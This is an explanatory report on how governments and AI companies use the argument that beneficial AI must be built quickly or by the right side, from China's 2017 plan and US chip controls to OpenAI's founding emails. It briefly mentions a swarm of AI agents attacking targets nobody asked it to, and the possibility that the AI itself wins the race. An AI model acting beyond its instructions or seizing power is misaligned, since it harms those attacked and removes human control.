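# The race to build beneficial AI: how governments and companies use the argument, and what it does to competition and risk

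## What does it mean to race for beneficial AI?

Governments and companies often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that someone will win and others will lose. Many also give a moral reason to compete. Some argue that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, so it should come soon. Others argue that AI will give great power to whoever builds it first, so the right people should build it first. Critics reply that this talk speeds up the competition it describes and distracts from the dangers.

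A race framing is any description of AI development as a race, whether or not the race exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which offers no reason to race except winning. A beneficial-AI race framing adds another reason, either the good that AI will do or the harm that the right leader will prevent. States take part through national strategies, subsidies and limits on their companies' exports. The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable general AI models of their time.

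### One argument, taken apart

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first three paragraphs of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) contain nearly every version of the argument.

He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about a revival of democracy. He has personal reasons for urgency, because his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then turns to the dangers, including losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and says a commercially driven "race to the bottom" could make them all worse. He thinks holding back from AI would either deprive people of its benefits or just leave the technology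 to "authoritarian powers", while rushing it would be reckless. He writes that Anthropic has responded by trying to build carefully, succeed commercially, and make safety something on which AI companies compete. He calls this a "race to the top".

Any argument for racing to build beneficial AI has four parts: a benefit, a rival, a reason to hurry, and a policy that supposedly follows. For Amodei, the benefits are medical cures and economic growth. The main rivals are authoritarian powers, followed closely by careless companies. He has two reasons to hurry: people are dying now of diseases that AI might cure by the mid-2030s, and others will build the technology if Anthropic does not. For most of Anthropic's history, the policy was to build frontier models, but carefully.

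In the fourth paragraph Amodei changes the policy but leaves the prize, the rival and the clock almost untouched. He now wants companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, which he calls pacing. Diseases are as deadly as before, and the authoritarian powers are still there. His estimate of how speed affects risk has changed, because AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI and a swarm of OpenAI's agents has attacked targets that nobody asked it to attack. So a prize, a rival and a clock support going faster only if the speaker also believes that speed brings the prize closer without making a disaster much more likely or spurring the rival on. People who make the argument often leave this premise out, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is true.

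The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* makes an argument with the same structure. It warns that AI in the wrong hands could serve dictators as a surveillance tool and help terrorists build bioweapons. It concludes that the United Kingdom and the West must lead because the technology is "so promising and so dangerous". That may be right about dictators, but it is less obvious for terrorists, who could misuse a Western model as readily as a Chinese one. The danger from terrorists is at least as good a reason for controls as for speed.

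### Three forms of the argument

Amodei's paragraphs combine three claims that are worth separating. The distinction is original to this report, and most speakers mix the claims as freely as he does.

The benefits-first argument is the claim that there is a duty to build AI quickly for the people it would cure, feed or enrich, because people will die if it is delayed. Strictly speaking, the argument doesn't depend on a human rival, because the race is against disease or poverty, and a cure helps a patient just as much whether it comes from Boston or Shanghai.

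The right-winner argument is the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway, so a democratic state or a careful company must build it before a worse one does. Anthropic gives the national version in a document on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." In this version, the size of the lead matters, and a country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by developing AI faster. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stresses actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

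A race to the top is a competition in which rivals gain by having better safeguards, so standards rise. Unlike the other two races, it doesn't require anyone to finish first. If a company sets a high standard and all its competitors match it, the company no longer stands out, but it has achieved its goal. It still has to be near the front of AI development, because otherwise its competitors would have little reason to follow it. This reasoning leads people who want safety to build frontier models.

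The three forms lead to different answers about concrete decisions. The table shows the answers that seem to follow from each form for someone who holds only that one.

| Decision | Benefits-first argument | Right-winner argument | Race to the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell advanced AI chips to a rival state | Yes, if more computing power anywhere means earlier cures | No, because it narrows the lead | No clear answer |
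| Share safety methods with competitors | Yes, since patients lose nothing by it | Not if the methods also make the rival's models more useful | Yes, so that others match them |
| Join a one-year slowdown | No, unless it averts a disaster that would cost more lives than the delay | Yes, if the rival slows too or the lead survives | Yes, if developers spend the year on safeguards |

People who share one form of the argument can still disagree about policy. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance" and the West does not (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in *Mutually Assured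 Deregulation*, 2025). Anthropic fears the same rival, but in its document it focuses on computing power, where democracies are ahead, and urges them not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei concludes in his September essay that developers can slow down without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". Fear of China alone does not settle whether less regulation, tighter control of chips or a managed slowdown is best.

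### What would make it a race

The EA Forum's entry *AI race* describes a technology race as "winner-take-all", meaning that the team that gets there first collects all or most of the benefits. Most competition over technology is not a race in this sense. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that no part of American car policy rests on winning a "car race" against China. Countries make cars of varying quality and trade them.

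Much of what people call the AI race fails this test. In slides for a talk titled *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh lists national strategies, recruitment of researchers, business applications and emerging markets. He describes these as many different competitions, with different leaders that change over time, and notes that competition can drive innovation. A hospital in Nairobi can buy a good diagnostic system regardless of which country trained the best model that year.

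The strict sense of a race becomes plausible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and Rendall and colleagues set a high bar, requiring AI to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. This disagreement makes AGI an unclear finish line. *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance*, a commentary in The Strategist, makes a related point by contrasting AI with the space race, which had clear milestones and endpoints.

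But a race without a finish line can still have a winner. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, a small lead may compound. A country six months ahead might eventually gain what writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate every rival lastingly. Whether leads compound in this way is an empirical question, and Rendall and colleagues report several reasons for doubt: procurement and production are slow, espionage could erase a lead, and nuclear deterrents may be hard even for a superhuman AI to neutralise. Still, a government can fear falling behind without being sure of the outcome.

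Alexander gives the company version of the reply. If badly designed AI could destroy humanity, then companies that care about alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want) might reasonably try to reach the dangerous level before companies that don't. But he adds a condition that others tend to skip, which is that arriving first helps only if the careful company has a method that works and the time to use it. When he wrote, nobody knew how to align such systems, so the question of who should win had no practical importance.

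Winner-take-all stakes also explain the race to the bottom, in which each rival drops safeguards to keep up, so that standards fall. Extra testing delays a model's release, so a developer that skips it may win. Its competitors then have a reason to skip their own tests, even if nobody wants an unsafe product. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares the result to the nuclear arms race, where taking part may serve each side's short-term interest but leave everyone worse off.

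The case for racing often has this structure too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct it as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They dispute this setup, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look. If they are right about the opponent, a state's decision to race affects what its rival does, and racing is no longer the obvious choice.

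### Talk, contest and victory

The word "race" covers several problems. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race to develop AI. Its examples are cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher chance of conflict. In his slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh also asks "What if race is won?", which adds the risk from someone winning.

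Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. Officials who believe that a rival has dropped its safety reviews may drop their own, which gives the rival real evidence of a race. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger was that countries which believed they were in a race would all rush unsafe systems into use, not that any one of them would fall behind. Verity Harding, formerly head of global policy at DeepMind, likewise calls the arms-race framing a self-fulfilling prophecy in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. These predictions about how people behave need evidence of their own. There is also a risk in avoiding such talk, because if a rival really is racing, a government that refuses to say so may find out too late.

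A real race creates risks whatever people call it. Frontier developers that compete for customers and researchers have reasons to hurry even if no politician ever mentions China, so better rhetoric would not remove that pressure. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) argues that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. The remedies differ, however, because officials can stop using the metaphor on their own, while ending the race takes some agreement between the competitors and probably a way to check that they keep it.

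Every right-winner argument treats a victory for the right side as the good outcome. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could turn a world of independent powers into a hierarchy with itself at the top. Citizens of other democracies might not welcome that, and a government without rivals abroad may grow less careful at home. Grace (2023) raises a worse possibility, that the AI itself ultimately wins the race. A defender of racing can answer that somebody will win regardless, and that a democracy with courts and elections is the best candidate. This is a serious answer, but it depends heavily on the first claim. If slowing down is possible, racing must be compared with that option too.

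Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for ways of framing the rush to powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress, broadly by treating AI as a shared priority for the global good. In his slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the ideal case as a safe, controlled and globally cooperative venture in which people everywhere are convinced that they will share in the benefits. He later co-wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), on how far AI safety resembles things like a stable climate, where one country's effort helps the others. The cooperative and race framings have the same goal but differ on whether it is a loss when someone else reaches it. It plainly isn't a loss if someone else develops a cancer drug, but it may well be if they develop a weapon. One general-purpose model could help to make either, so neither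 framing fits the whole technology.

### Framing, fact and motive

Arguments about the AI race often go wrong because people treat three questions as one: whether there is a contest and who is in it, whether "race" is a useful description of it, and why the speaker describes it that way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique that addresses all three, claiming that the US–China race for dominance began as a fiction, that Western speakers use it to justify progress at all costs, and that many of its promoters stand to gain. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an investor may profit from fear of China even if China is racing, and the policy that investor favours may still not help.

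A true framing can also mislead by what it leaves out. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that Western policymakers who look only at the US–China competition overlook an emerging network of forums that already cooperate on AI. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that in a race, ethical principles risk becoming a means of getting ahead instead of an end in themselves. The same could happen in a race to the top if companies came to value safety mainly because it sells.

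Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei as a warning that was also "a positioning statement", in which a billionaire begged society to restrain a technology his own company was racing to build. The Decoder reported that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026. Amodei plainly has a financial interest in people believing that AI is immensely powerful and that Anthropic is the careful company. He may also believe both claims himself, and they may be true despite his interest in them.

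One partial test of sincerity is whether speakers accept conclusions that go against their own interests. Amodei commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its competitors do the same, which counts in his favour. But he also says that coordinated pacing would let developers do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the larger part of his plan might require little sacrifice from Anthropic. Neither fact settles whether he is sincere. Motive is most relevant to claims that outsiders can't check, such as how capable an unreleased model is or how close a rival has come, and frontier developers are often the only source for those.

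## How have governments used the argument?

Governments are easier to check than companies because they publish strategies and orders that give reasons. But those reasons may not be the real ones. A ministry that wants a bigger budget can point to a foreign rival, and a president who dislikes regulation can say that regulation helps China. A useful test in each case is whether officials would have done much the same thing without the race.

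### China sets a date

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national strategy for AI, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Its opening lines speak of seizing a strategic opportunity and building "China's first-mover advantage". Under the targets listed in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), China would keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and applications by 2030.

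The State Council's plan contains all four parts of the argument. It promised better health care, schooling and care for an ageing population. It singled out no rival country, but it said the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to become more competitive and more secure. It set three dates as deadlines, and the measure it proposed was state support for research and industry. So Americans did not invent the race language on their own, whatever the Chinese government's priorities have been since.

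Inside China, the plan probably enlarged a boom already under way. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology giants had put a lot of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), written within weeks of the plan, describes mid-sized companies showing off self-driving cars, as well as Shanghai metro advertisements for English lessons taught by AI.

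American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the publication of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer. The defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS, a think tank, soon sponsored an article in The Atlantic that ranked the AI race as equal to the space race or above it. In February 2019 President Trump signed an order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which the government's *AI Action Plan* page still lists among its achievements. The order's title implies that the United States was already ahead, and China's target gave it a reason to hurry. Beijing had set the 2030 deadline for itself, but Americans could easily read it as the date by which they would lose.

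In 2019, Mark Esper, then US Secretary of Defense, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It is hard to say how much of that increase was due to rivalry with China, because AI also improved enormously in those years and the Pentagon might have wanted more of it even without a rival.

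### The case for denying chips

In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its final report, in 2021, is close to a pure right-winner argument. The commissioners promised mainly security and the survival of democratic values. They named China as the rival, saying its "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", and wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025.

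According to Transformer, the commissioners asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. Many of them came from the technology industry, which stood to gain from the first three requests. But export controls reduce American companies' sales, which makes it harder to dismiss the report as self-interested.

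Chips were an obvious place to apply pressure, because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced ones, and the United States and its close allies have near-monopolies on many of the steps in making them. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a fixed margin was no longer enough and that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

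The Commerce Department's official reasons for the controls were military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Transformer adds another, the belief that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to have it would gain irreversible dominance. The evidence for this is mostly the backgrounds of the officials involved. A WIRED investigation traced the key work on the controls to several officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the Commission.

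Someone with that background probably took AGI seriously, but a person's career history doesn't show why a government acted. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and according to Transformer's chronology, senior officials became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT. The belief therefore explains the later years of Biden's policy better than it explains the first rule. By January 2025, Axios reporters were writing that every background conversation with his top officials "came back to China".

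Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, under its earlier name of Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups that the article says shaped the controls. The article discloses this. Criticising its own funder's network adds some credibility, but the author was also drawing on a forthcoming paper that she wrote with other critics of the race narrative.

A government can deny weapons technology to an adversary without believing in an AI race, as the United States did to the Soviet Union for decades. That practice could explain some controls on chips, but it explains less well the desire for the largest possible lead, which makes most sense if leads compound. The race framing therefore seems to have determined how broad the controls were.

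In January 2025, as the last step of its policy, the Biden administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have set rules for access to computing power around the world, not only in China. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that the rules were unprecedented and angered allies and partners.

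### The same race with a different finish line

After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump continued to treat AI development as a race but changed what counted as winning it. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In its epigraph, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The plan's introduction promises new drugs, materials and sources of energy, and the reading of ancient scrolls. It calls this an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". It refers to rivals as "our global competitors", and the plan names China when it discusses international bodies. The plan is vaguer about timing than the State Council, describing the opportunity as "ours to seize, or to lose". It proposes cutting "red tape", building data centres and power plants faster, steering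 federal money away from states whose AI laws it considers burdensome, and persuading other countries to buy American AI.

The plan's weak point is its claim that dominance will bring the promised benefits, since a cure works no matter which country finds it. A defender could answer that a leading country is sure of access, while one that depends on a hostile supplier is not. This is a reasonable point about chips or military software, but the plan doesn't make it about medicine. It says only that winning the race "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing".

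The document does more than deregulate. It gives the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the job of evaluating frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also calls for plans to respond to AI incidents, and for enforceable screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA to federally funded researchers. Caleb Withers, another researcher commenting for CNAS, notes that it had been unclear whether the testing centre would survive the change of administration. Evidently, a government worried about rivals and terrorists was still willing to adopt some precautions, mostly ones that a security agency would want anyway.

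Other members of the administration used the race to argue directly against caution. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes Vice President Vance's worry that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the military to integrate AI into a range of systems, on the grounds that "speed wins". He said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", a premise that others tend to leave unstated, but he estimated neither risk. The fear was bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere".

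The largest change was in chips. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for sale abroad, with chips, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The order's stated aim is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

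Two successive presidents cited fear of the same rival to justify opposite policies, the first restricting chip exports and the second selling chips around the world. Their administrations disagreed about what winning the race meant. If AGI is near and the first country to build it dominates the rest, a chip that leaks to a rival could help it win. If AI is more like earlier computing platforms, where customers tend to stay with their first supplier, each chip sold abroad ties another country to American technology. Several of Trump's officials held the second view. According to Transformer, his adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had a commercial reason to agree with Sacks and had called export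 controls "misguided".

Trump's policy still restricted what adversaries could buy. Export packages must comply with American export controls, and the Action Plan proposes new limits on parts for chip-making machines and features that verify a chip's location. On paper, this policy of selling to friends and denying adversaries resembles the entente strategy, a proposal that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, deny rivals chips, and share benefits with states that join. But the Action Plan offers its alliance to "all countries willing to join", and membership depended on buying American technology rather than on being a democracy. Some of the first large deals were with Gulf monarchies.

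In practice, the administration moved the line between friends and adversaries too. It reversed its own ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Geoffrey Gertz, also writing for CNAS, says that the reversal left many allies asking what the American strategy was. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the considerably more powerful H200. Sacks used a race argument for this kind of sale as well, saying he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. An official can therefore cite the race as a reason to sell chips to China or to refuse. The choice depends on how fast the official expects China could replace American chips, and whether AGI is expected to arrive first.

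Talk of dominance may also hurt sales. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, sees a tension between publicly seeking dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers, and a supplier that says it intends to dominate their markets gives them another reason to buy elsewhere.

### A race for scientific discovery

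In November 2025 Trump extended the argument to science. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets in one platform, where researchers would train models and build AI agents that test hypotheses.

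Under the Genesis Mission, the Secretary of Energy had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the mission's platform working on one of them. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), the White House claimed that research that once took years could take weeks or months. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has since said the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

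The order names no rival country, but Darío Gil, the official who runs the mission, named one at an event in April 2026. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that he spoke of the pace set by "strategic competitors and adversaries outside, namely China", and added, "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time."

The race adds a good deal to the case for faster science on some of the challenges. A breakthrough in semiconductors could have military uses, so it matters who has it first and whether they share it. The race adds very little to the case for faster medical research, where the benefits-first argument would favour working with any laboratory that could help, in any country. The order has one sentence on international scientific collaboration, which tells officials to look for opportunities "to the extent appropriate", and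 much more on vetting users and protecting data.

The budget is a better guide than the language to how seriously the government takes a scientific race. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced $293 million for teams working on the challenges. But the president's 2027 budget request, Liu notes, would cut the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic science, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under Biden, thought the new grants were good in themselves but worried about the proposed cut, since the foundation had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman, made a similar complaint about the Department of Energy's own science budget.

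It is odd to announce a race for scientific discovery while proposing to halve the budget of the agency that funds so many of the scientists, even if AI makes each remaining research dollar go further. A spokesperson for the foundation called its work complementary to Genesis.

Congress has not treated the Genesis Mission as a wartime emergency. After a year, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it and industry partners another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing power and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the U.S. Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for work related to Genesis. The department has still escalated its rhetoric. Its website now refers to a "global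 SI race" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") and says it will ultimately be a race for scientific talent.

### The contest to provide AI for everyone

At the United Nations, governments use a gentler form of the argument, competing to be the one that brings AI's benefits to poorer countries. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution led by the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted one led by China on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution, and neither resolution is binding.

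Neither text names a rival, but the rivalry shows in the Chinese draft's call for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, made less than two years after Washington cut off China's supply of advanced chips. This race was fairly harmless. As long as the help arrives, poorer countries lose nothing when two great powers compete to sponsor it.

The American position hardened the following year. The Action Plan says that too many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct", or have let Chinese companies influence their standards. Michael Depp of CNAS doubts that this was much of a change in policy, because the United States had long been sceptical of the UN making enforceable rules for AI. He also points out that the United States had itself proposed some vague codes of conduct.

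Three days after the US Action Plan came out, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. His government also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covers safety, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes the proposal as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would offer the Global South training, research partnerships and open-source models.

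The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that for a year no country formally announced that it would join the organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, along with ten African states. None of the members that The Next Web names belongs to the European Union. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, but the organisation sits outside the UN system. At the time of the signing, it had yet to show what it could do.

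The stated purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization is to steer AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the organization as China's answer to a call from the Global South to ensure that AI is "used for good". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping said AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country. He did not name the country, but he appeared to mean the United States.

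Some of Xi's promises are specific enough to check. An AI-generated summary of the news in Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 nations. If China keeps them, a farmer who hears about a flood in time will benefit whatever the motive was. According to the same summary, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for access to advanced models and computing power. China would find that promise much harder to keep because it is itself short of advanced chips.

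The conference was also good for business. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) quotes the city's vice-mayor calling it China's "first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", and reports 32 Shanghai AI projects worth more than 40.9 billion yuan. The American export programme similarly combines public benefit with commerce, and competes for many of the same customers. Egan warns that American companies have concentrated on reaching AGI and neglected the practical applications that partner countries want. She argues that this gives China an opportunity, and that the United States may be losing the competition to supply other countries as a result.

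Europe claims it can lead by being trusted. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the AI arms race"), analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They found that the EU presented AI as opaque and likely to raise questions of liability, and promoted its own attention to risk as a European trademark. The EU also put more weight on cooperation than the United States, which tended to define success as an advantage over others. But all three treated AI more as a tool for advancing their own interests than as a common good.

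The European papers that Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2018 to 2021. By April 2025, when the European Commission published its "AI Continent" plan, it wanted computing power as well as trust. In the plan, the Commission promises a more competitive economy and AI that people can rely on, and it treats the global race, led by the United States and China, as still open. The largest measure is a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. Europe could in principle pursue both goals, since developing AI carefully also takes computing power. But competing in the race gives Europe a reason to regard the rules on which it based its claim to be different as a handicap.

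India's case for moving quickly was about access to AI. Its government worried that a few countries and companies would own the technology and everyone else would have to rent it, but it named no rival to beat. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. The series had begun in 2023 with Britain's AI Safety Summit, but India organised its meeting around people, planet and progress, with health, farming and access to computing power among the main subjects. At home, the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups.

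The oldest of these gatherings is AI for Good, a summit that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, has run in Geneva since 2017. Companies use it to show robots and applications that could help meet the UN's development goals. Critics say that this flatters the industry. In a keynote at the 2025 summit, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that "AI for good" often offers a technical fix for a social problem and improves the image of the companies selling it. By her account, the organisers pressed her shortly before the talk to remove material about Gaza and about the conduct of large technology firms. If so, the organisers had trouble accommodating debate about what counts as good. These criticisms don't make a flood warning or a diagnostic tool less useful, but because the summit selects for success stories, it is poor evidence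 of how much good AI is doing overall.

### Which measures did the race cause?

The race framing caused a measure if officials would not have adopted it, or would have adopted something much smaller, had they not seen AI as a race. Nobody can rerun the decisions, so the evidence is indirect. One piece of evidence is that chip policy reversed between Biden and Trump while the race framing stayed the same. Something else therefore caused the reversal, probably a mixture of beliefs about AGI, commercial pressure and the new president's interest in making deals.

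The 2022 chip controls remain the measure that the framing most likely caused. They hurt American exporters and offered the public no new medicine or cheaper energy. Their whole purpose was to keep a rival further behind, as Sullivan had said in advance. The framing may only partly explain the 2025 export programme. Its stated aim is to displace adversaries' technology, but a president who favours American exports might have subsidised them anyway.

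The evidence is weaker for deregulation. Trump's party favoured lighter regulation long before it worried about Chinese AI, and the same plan attacks "radical climate dogma", which has little to do with China. The race argument may have won over some people who would otherwise have objected, but the plan is not evidence that it did. The diplomatic cases are even harder to judge, because governments rarely admit that they are being generous in order to outdo someone.

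| Case | Promised good | Rival | Clock | Measure | Role of the race framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's plan, 2017 | Health, schooling, growth | Developed countries | 2020, 2025, 2030 | State support for AI | Accompanied a boom already under way; alarmed Washington |
| US Commission, 2021 | Security, democratic values | China | Ready by 2025 | Advice on spending and chip controls | Probably helped to cause later controls |
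| US chip controls, 2022 | Security | China | Largest possible lead | Denial of chips and equipment | Probable cause of their breadth |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | Cures, jobs, a "golden age" | "Global competitors", China | "Ours to seize, or to lose" | Deregulation, faster building | Mostly accompanied |
| US AI exports, 2025 | Growth, useful applications | "Adversaries" | Before others buy from rivals | Subsidised sales abroad | Partial cause |
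| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Faster discovery | China, according to its director | 60 to 270 days | Shared platform, grants | Accompanied; Congress refused much of the money |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Sustainable development | None named | None binding | Non-binding commitments | Accompanied |
| China-led AI organisation, 2026 | AI for all humanity | A "solo" power | Five years of pledges | Treaty, training places | Accompanied; rivalry a likely motive |
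| EU "AI Continent", 2025 | Competitive, trustworthy AI | US and China | While the race is still open | Computing centres | Possible cause of their scale |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Wider access | None named | Before ownership concentrates | Declarations, subsidised computing | Little race framing |

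## How have companies used it?

A company has more to gain from the argument than a government does, because a company that persuades people it should build AI first also gets to sell the product. Outsiders can usually judge a company only by its public statements. OpenAI is an exception, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against it made public years of its founders' private emails.

### Someone other than Google

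In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and whose staff would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. He said the project would "aggressively support all regulation". The email is in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a collection on the forum LessWrong.

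This is a right-winner argument in which the rival is a company. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading laboratory working on AGI. Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two other OpenAI founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him in 2017 that they too feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. The published emails contain very little evidence for this view of Hassabis and no real discussion of Altman's premise that nobody could stop AI.

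OpenAI's founders soon used the argument against one another. In autumn 2017 they were negotiating the creation of a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman replied that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator". Musk ended the talks, left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By then, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace had left to found Anthropic.

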